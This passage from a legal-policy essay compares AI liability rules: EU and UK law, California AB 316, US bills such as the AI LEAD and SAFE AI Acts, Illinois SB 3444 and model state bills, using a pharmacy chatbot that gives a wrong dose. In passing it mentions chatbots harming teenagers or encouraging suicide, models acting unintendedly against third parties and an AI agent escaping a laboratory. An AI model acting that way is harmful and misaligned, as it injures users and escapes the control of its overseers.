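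The judges ruled that those notices had no effect on the public nuisance claims, because neither statute applied to abatement. They said money for treatment centres could count as abatement, whereas compensation for an addicted person's lost earnings would be damages. A state suing an AI company over harm to teenagers' mental health might therefore ask for clinics instead of compensation, partly to keep joint liability.

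### When a company cannot pay

A defendant's money can disappear quickly, as it did at Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that investors once valued at more than $1 billion. In October 2026, Futurism reported in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy" that the company, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, was bankrupt. The company announced in December, in "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction", that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform. The sale still needed court approval.

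In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets and the lawyers who run the case normally get paid before injured people do. If that left $20 million for victims and other ordinary creditors who were owed $200 million, someone with a $1 million judgment would get $100,000. A buyer can usually take the bankrupt company's assets free of its old debts, so a chatbot can go on earning money for its new owner while the people it injured share what is left of the sale price. Canada's tobacco settlement avoided this by drawing on the cigarette makers' future profits.

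A solvent second defendant, such as the supplier of the chatbot's model, can be required to cover what an insolvent one can't pay, but only under joint and several liability. Jurors usually don't hear about any of this, and courts often exclude evidence of a defendant's wealth as irrelevant to fault, so the rule on shared liability has to deal with insolvency.

Insurance reduces the amount the customer can't collect without changing anyone's share. If the bankrupt chain had a policy covering up to $250,000, the customer would collect $650,000 under several liability instead of $400,000. The majority in Sindell's case also relied on insurance. It reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while the cost may ruin an injured person.

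AI is hard to insure, however. An insurer normally relies on most of its customers having no accident in a given year, but a flaw in one widely used model could injure customers of hundreds of businesses at once. Policies may therefore exclude AI or cap the total payout. Insurance can also make a firm careless unless the insurer charges more to firms that skip precautions. Colorado's law allows developers and deployers to claim on insurance but voids many contracts that would make one of them cover the other's liability for discrimination. This makes sense because an insurer can price the risk, while a small deployer that signs a standard contract usually can't.

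A compensation fund could pay only the shares that victims cannot collect, unlike the vaccine fund, which largely replaces lawsuits against manufacturers. In the pharmacy case with a bankrupt chain, the fund would pay $500,000, covering the chain's $350,000 and the regulator's $150,000. The developer would still owe its $400,000, so it would still have a reason to be careful. The fund could then take over the customer's claim against the bankrupt chain and recover a little of what it paid.

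### Prevention first, resources second

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggests weighing each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it (Kolt, 2025). A party's ability to pay would therefore affect its share. A court would look at who had the safety test results, who could change the system's design or operation, and who had the technical expertise and money to respond.

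Kolt prefers this to dividing liability mainly by culpability, because under that approach companies could point to an AI agent's autonomy to escape blame. Dividing liability by actual control has a similar flaw, because a firm that owed less when it had less control over its agent would benefit from not supervising it. Asking what the firm could have controlled removes that advantage.

In the pharmacy case, the first factor points to both companies, and more strongly to the developer, which had the test results. This factor resembles Calabresi's test but lets more than one party qualify. The second factor is harder to defend as a measure of anyone's share. If the developer were rich and the chain nearly bankrupt, the developer might pay more because the chain had neglected its finances. Firms would also have a reason to put risky products into subsidiaries with hardly any money.

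Companies' resources are a better guide for deciding who should cover a shortfall than for deciding who deserves a larger share. A court could set the shares by fault and by each party's ability to prevent the harm, then make a solvent company at fault cover what a bankrupt one owes. The developer could fairly object if it had no say in choosing its partner, but it can refuse to supply a chain that has no insurance. The customer has no practical way to check the chain's finances before asking about a medicine.

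## Judging the proposed rules for AI liability

Legislators ultimately decide whether a solvent company has to cover a bankrupt partner's share. Since 2022 they have proposed very different rules for AI. California's is in force, and the European Union's will apply from 9 December 2026. Most of the others are bills or drafts.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older apps stay under the old rules. It defines software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether software is one.

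Under the directive, the manufacturer has to pay whether or not it took care. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. The pharmacy chain and the developer would therefore each be liable for the whole award. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim.

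The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can also presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A company also escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defence.

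The directive applies less clearly to what a chatbot tells people, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old rules, on an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the tip had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. But a chatbot that invents a dose has malfunctioned, which is not true of a newspaper that prints a writer's mistake. That distinction should favour the customer, although no court has yet applied it under the new rules.

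The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based rules by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the harmful output. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) called for the directive to go further and make providers of general-purpose AI strictly liable. The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal most hurts people whose harm the product directive excludes, such as a shopkeeper who loses money because an AI tool miscalculated a tax bill.

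English law has no general statute on AI liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, publishes legal statements on how existing law applies to new technology. In January 2026 it issued a draft statement on AI harms for consultation, concluding that existing private law can deal with them. An AI system is not a legal person, so liability falls on people and companies, mostly through contract and negligence. The statement does not bind courts, but judges have relied on the taskforce's earlier work. In 2019, for example, an English judge adopted its analysis of whether cryptocurrency counts as property.

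### California and Congress

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A California company therefore could not use the argument that the Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be making about its chatbot. But the law does not create strict liability, so a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. The responsibility gap remains, since a victim who cannot prove carelessness or a defect still loses.

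The most detailed liability bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim could win against a developer by proving any one of these, along with a causal link to the harm:

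1. The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
2. It did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
3. It made a specific promise about the product that turned out to be false.
4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way.

Only the fourth ground is strict liability in the bill's own terms. For a careless design, the victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This requirement follows a change in American product law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* dates the change to 1998, when the Restatement (Third) moved design claims towards weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence. The bill does not specify whether a victim relying on the fourth ground must also identify a safer design. If courts required this, the fourth ground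 would add little to the first.

The bill covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Developers do not have to warn of obvious dangers, but courts must presume that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a judge must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money.

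The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, and a victim would not have to argue over whether an unsold model counts as a product. Liability is a minor part of the proposal. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, stresses safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Most measures other than the emergency power would start only after 18 months.

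Other drafts take a similar approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

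### Bills that protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It was the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for publishing information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The protection applies when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. The developer must publish how it trained and tested the model and where the model is known to fail, and it loses the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The professional remains liable for careless work. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

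The idea behind the RISE Act is reasonable, since a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can check its answers. But it depends heavily on the doctor having time to do so. The radiology experiments showed that mock jurors already blame the professional more when the AI was right and the human missed the problem. The RISE Act would also make the professional the main target when the AI was wrong.

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the developer of a very large model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by conduct of the model that would be a crime if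 a human did it. To qualify for this protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its tests. OpenAI supported the bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

A developer that has a protocol can also satisfy the bill by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. The bill does not require the models to pass. The agency must be free to release information about its evaluations of public models, which is better than the secrecy of the 2026 federal framework, but it does not have to release any. A company could therefore gain protection from victims' claims by agreeing to tests whose results the victims never see.

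### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The bills have no legal force unless a state passes them.

Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make an advanced general-purpose model a product and its developer the manufacturer. Harmful outputs would count as part of the product even if nobody foresaw them, so a court could not separate a chatbot's design from its words as the court in *Garcia* did. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for a defective model if their conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning,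 or extra training for a particular job, would not count.

The victim would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law. The bill lists what a court should consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how thoroughly the developer tested it, and whether it documented known limitations in a form that deployers could use. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If they could not produce the records, the court could assume the missing evidence was unfavourable to them.

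The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), classes the development of the most powerful models with blasting and storing explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The harm must amount to one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 substantial injuries
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
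- more than $1 billion of property damage

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says that the proposed law would hold liable only the few companies that train or control these models. It would exempt deployers, users, universities and cloud providers, though victims could still sue them under other laws. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

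The Illinois bill and the catastrophe bill use the same death threshold but attach opposite consequences to it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to make a chemical weapon that kills people but injures no one else, and each death counts as a $5 million loss. The developer's safeguards were careless, but it followed its published protocol. The table ignores the criminal's share.

| Deaths | Ordinary negligence law | Institute's catastrophe bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
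|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $495 million | $495 million, under ordinary law | $495 million, under ordinary law |
| 100 | $500 million | $500 million, with no need to prove carelessness | Nothing |

Under the Illinois bill, the hundredth death would save the developer $495 million. A threshold is defensible if larger harms bring heavier duties, as they do under the institute's bill. It is much harder to justify letting a company owe less for being careless on a larger scale. The best defence of the Illinois bill is that no company could pay for such a catastrophe anyway, so published safety plans are worth more than a claim against a bankrupt company. But a legislature could require the plans and still allow claims.

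### The pharmacy case under each rule

The table assumes the same facts and fault percentages as before, a loss of $1 million, and an award reduced by the customer's 10% share of the fault. For California, it also assumes a negligence claim in which half of the loss is economic, such as medical bills and lost pay. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain.

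| Rule | Who owes the customer | Customer collects | If the chain is bankrupt | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Developer and chain, each for the whole | $900,000 | $900,000 | A defect that caused the injury |
| English law | Developer and chain, each for the whole | $900,000 | $900,000 | Carelessness that caused the injury |
| California law with AB 316 | Developer and chain | $825,000 | $650,000 | Carelessness that caused the injury |
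| AI LEAD Act, if the chain is only a deployer | Developer | $400,000 or $900,000 | $400,000 or $900,000 | One of the four grounds, and causation |
| AI LEAD Act, if the chain is also a developer | Developer and chain, each for its own part | $750,000 | $400,000 | One of the four grounds against each, and causation |
| Institute's product liability bill | Developer and chain, each for the whole | $900,000 | $900,000 | A defect that caused the injury |
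| Institute's catastrophe bill | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | A catastrophe |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably nobody | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | An unintended action against a third party |

The AI LEAD Act has two rows because its definitions overlap. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and an application counts as a system, so the chain is a developer of its own app and is liable to the customer for its own carelessness. But another clause protects a deployer that merely licenses a product. A judge who followed that clause would ask whether the chain had substantially modified the model. Removing the pharmacist changed how the shop worked but not the model, so the judge would probably dismiss the claim against the chain.

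The developer would then be the only defendant, and the bill does not make clear whether the developer would owe the whole loss or only its own 40%. Where both companies are liable, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The two parts of that phrase conflict, since joint and several liability normally means that one company can owe the whole loss. The figures in the table assume that "portion" has its literal meaning, so the developer owes only its 40%. A court that applied joint and several liability in the normal way would award $900,000.

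The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would leave the customer's position under state law unchanged, because no professional used the app and nobody suffered a catastrophe. If the chain had kept the pharmacist, and the pharmacist had missed the wrong dose, the RISE Act could have protected the developer. With that protection, in a state with several liability and the same percentages, the customer would have collected $350,000 from the chain instead of $750,000 from the two companies. The developer would have been protected only if it had published the known error, and sending a technical annex to one of its customers is not publication.

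The catastrophe bill would not cover a single overdose on its own, because one death is far below its threshold. But the threshold counts deaths caused by all of a developer's models over any 12 months. If those models caused 100 deaths in that time through wrong doses, dangerous advice and other failures, the bill would apply to every death. The customer's family might learn only much later that their claim had become one for strict liability. The bill partly allows for this by giving victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

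### Reaching the companies that knew and could act

As found earlier, the developer knew about the wrong dose, the chain controlled the pharmacist's check, and either could have prevented the injury cheaply. The European directive and the institute's product liability bill therefore hold the right companies liable. The two would pay the customer $900,000, then divide that cost in proportion to their fault, with the developer bearing $480,000 and the chain $420,000. The institute's bill also directs courts to consider who had information about the model's risks, which would probably increase the developer's share.

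The AI LEAD Act works well for holding the developer liable but poorly for the deployer. Under its rule on warnings, a warning must give an ordinary user enough information, and a technical annex plainly did not. But if the judge dismisses the chain from the case, it pays nothing, even though it removed the check and skipped two months of testing. American law has long required more of a company that puts someone else's component into its own product. Lawfare describes the 1916 New York case *MacPherson v. Buick* as the one that let injured people sue a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. The wheel that collapsed on Donald MacPherson's car came from another firm, and Buick was liable because it had not inspected the wheel properly. A chain that does not check a model's answers about its own medicines is in much the same position.

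The AI LEAD Act is probably meant to spare small businesses from liability when they buy a chatbot they cannot test. That is sensible, but the institute's bill would do it more precisely, by making deployers liable only to the extent that their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. However, under that bill a small firm with a minor role could still have to pay the whole award if the developer went bankrupt. A threshold like Pennsylvania's, which imposes joint liability only on firms with a large share of the fault, would solve that problem.

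AB 316 does not direct liability to those with knowledge or control. The RISE Act directs it to the professional, who controls the final answer but knows only what the developer publishes about the AI. The SAFE AI draft puts it on developers, which works well when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory but less well when an agent acts on a business customer's instructions, because the customer may have chosen the task and the permissions.

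### Contracts, unpaid shares and deception

The European directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to a victim, but it leaves companies mostly free to divide the cost among themselves. A developer with strong bargaining power could therefore make the chain reimburse it for the whole $480,000, even though the developer was more at fault.

The American proposals are stricter on this point. Both of the institute's bills void any clause that makes another party indemnify a developer for liability under the bill. The product liability bill also voids terms that limit claims under it, which would probably void the $50,000 cap on the developer's liability to the chain in the earlier example. The AI LEAD Act bars contract terms between developers and deployers that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. That ban does not expressly cover clauses that make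 a deployer indemnify the developer, so a developer could argue that being reimbursed does not limit its liability to anyone. Congress could remove the doubt by adding indemnity clauses to the ban.

The rules differ in which part of the loss they leave unpaid. Under the European, English and institute rules, the two companies cover the regulator's 15%, and each pays the other's share if the other is bankrupt. Under California's rule, the customer does not recover $75,000 of the regulator's share, or another $175,000 if the chain cannot pay. The AI LEAD Act makes the chain pay a bankrupt developer's share but does not protect the customer if the chain is bankrupt. Many AI products need the opposite protection, since deployers are often the smaller and weaker companies. None of these rules creates a fund for cases where both companies are bankrupt.

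Deception makes surprisingly little difference under the proposals. None of them adopts Florida's rule that a company that deliberately deceived its victim cannot use the victim's carelessness to reduce the award. The AI LEAD Act comes closest by making a developer liable for a false promise even if the developer believed it. But if the chain advertised that a pharmacist checked every answer, the customer could rely on that provision only if the chain counted as a developer. The institute's bills preserve existing fraud claims, so the customer could still bring one, and Florida's rule would still apply in Florida.

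The Illinois bill is the weakest of these proposals. It protects a developer from lawsuits unless the developer caused the harm recklessly or intentionally, or did not publish a genuine summary of its tests. But the developer may redact the summary to protect trade secrets, which makes a misleading one hard to detect. The tobacco companies' memos became public mostly because people sued, and a developer protected from such suits would face less pressure to disclose its own.

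### Popular products

No proposal excuses a company just because many people use its product. The RISE Act's protection depends on who uses the AI, and the European defence for undiscoverable defects would apply equally to a product with ten users or a billion. That defence, which resembles comment k, would fairly protect developers from liability for unforeseeable errors, but not for errors that their own tests revealed.

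The Illinois bill favours the largest companies, because its protection covers only developers whose models were trained with an enormous amount of computing power or with computing power costing more than $100 million. A smaller developer whose model helped to cause the same catastrophe would face ordinary negligence law. Even if only the largest models are likely to cause such harm, as the sponsors could argue, that is a reason to regulate their developers more strictly.

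The institute's catastrophe bill counts total deaths, so wide use makes liability more likely. Suppose one developer's models have a billion users and cause 100 deaths in a year, and another's have a million users and cause 50. The second developer's models cause 500 times as many deaths per user, but only the first developer faces strict liability. Counting total deaths makes sense for a rule about catastrophe, but it makes the bill a poor substitute for ordinary product liability. The institute intends the bill to supplement other claims.

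### One rule for all AI, or several

Most of these proposals apply one test to very different uses of AI. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think this will usually be unworkable. They argue that courts should use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also doubt that AI's "black box", the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its output, is much of an obstacle. A court can decide whether a design was reasonable, or whether a published statement was defamatory, without knowing what happened inside the model.

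The pharmacy case supports the proposed rules' approach to black-box models. Nobody needs to know why the model produced the wrong dose, because the developer's tests had already shown that it did. Different rules for different uses also make sense, because the dangers of a hospital's scan reader differ from those of a companion chatbot.

It is hard to decide which rule applies when one model may answer a medical question, comfort a lonely teenager and book a flight in a single conversation. A company would argue for whichever category suited it, as software companies already do when they call their programs services. Abraham and Sharkey themselves consider the critical question to be whether tort law can manage different rules for what looks like the same subject. Sorting by the deployer's advertised purpose would work for the pharmacy app but would not help much with a general-purpose chatbot.

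In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, the law professor Kyle Logue proposes dividing liability by type of harm. For physical harm, he sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which victims would receive fixed benefits from an administrative body and give up their state lawsuits. He reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where the developer or adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider. The physical-harm scheme requires, among other conditions, that the remaining risk be insurable and strike people individually. A flaw in a widely used model fails that condition because it can harm many people at once, which also makes AI hard to insure. The scheme would still suit the pharmacy customer, who would not have to prove a defect or wait for two companies to settle which was at fault. But if fixed benefits replaced every lawsuit, they would also protect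 a developer that had concealed a warning, unless the statute made an exception.

### Putting most of the liability on users and deployers

Some writers would burden developers as little as possible and hold the firms and people who use AI responsible. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, would presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce. A milder proposal, a draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, would set national obligations for developers and leave the states in charge of how people use and deploy AI. Its stated reason is that a patchwork of state rules on design, training and release burdens developers, particularly startups and open-source communities. Ball would also preserve general law, including the common law, so a customer could still sue a careless developer for negligence.

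The case for holding deployers liable is partly that they know more about how a model is used. A developer supplies one model for thousands of purposes, and only the deployer knows that a particular customer will take a pill because of an answer. A firm that decides to use AI for dosing, hiring or lending also profits from that decision. If developers were liable for every use, they might forbid the risky ones, including some that do a lot of good.

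That argument is strong for risks that come from the deployer's choices, but it fails for risks that come from the model, which a deployer cannot retrain. If deployers paid for everything, the developer in the pharmacy case would have had no financial reason to send a plain email. Under the sensible version of this view, the deployer would be presumed liable for an unusual or dangerous use unless the customer or the deployer showed that the developer knew of the fault.

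### What liability cannot do alone

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence as the main basis for suing developers. Product liability covers products that are sold or distributed, so it misses harm from models that a company uses internally, stolen models and many free releases. The attack on Hugging Face is such a case. Liability for negligence depends only on whether the company took reasonable care. A court can also count the benefits that a powerful model brings to people other than its buyers, whereas strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful abilities.

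Negligence law also has gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes ways for judges to fill them. The law currently gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against anyone. Courts could recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Proving carelessness can also be expensive, so juries should be allowed to infer it when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide.

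This second proposal would help victims about as much as the European presumptions, without a new statute. It would not fully solve the problem in the pharmacy case, because a wrong answer is less shocking than one that encourages suicide, and every current model gives some wrong answers. The customer would still need the developer's test results, which are more direct evidence of what the developer knew than any inference.

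Ramakrishnan concludes that even with these changes, liability is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because it can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. The proposed rules deal with this problem unevenly. Under the institute's product liability bill, skipping tests or losing the records counts towards a finding of defect, which removes much of the advantage of not investigating. But the bill cannot make a developer look for dangers that no court would think to ask about. The Illinois bill rewards testing but mostly relies on the developer's own account of how well it was done.

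Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, in which officials or independent experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to this, since it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Officials could later be blamed for ignoring what the evaluators learned. Liability would still be needed, because the evaluators would look mainly for catastrophic dangers and could miss a wrong dose in a pharmacy app.
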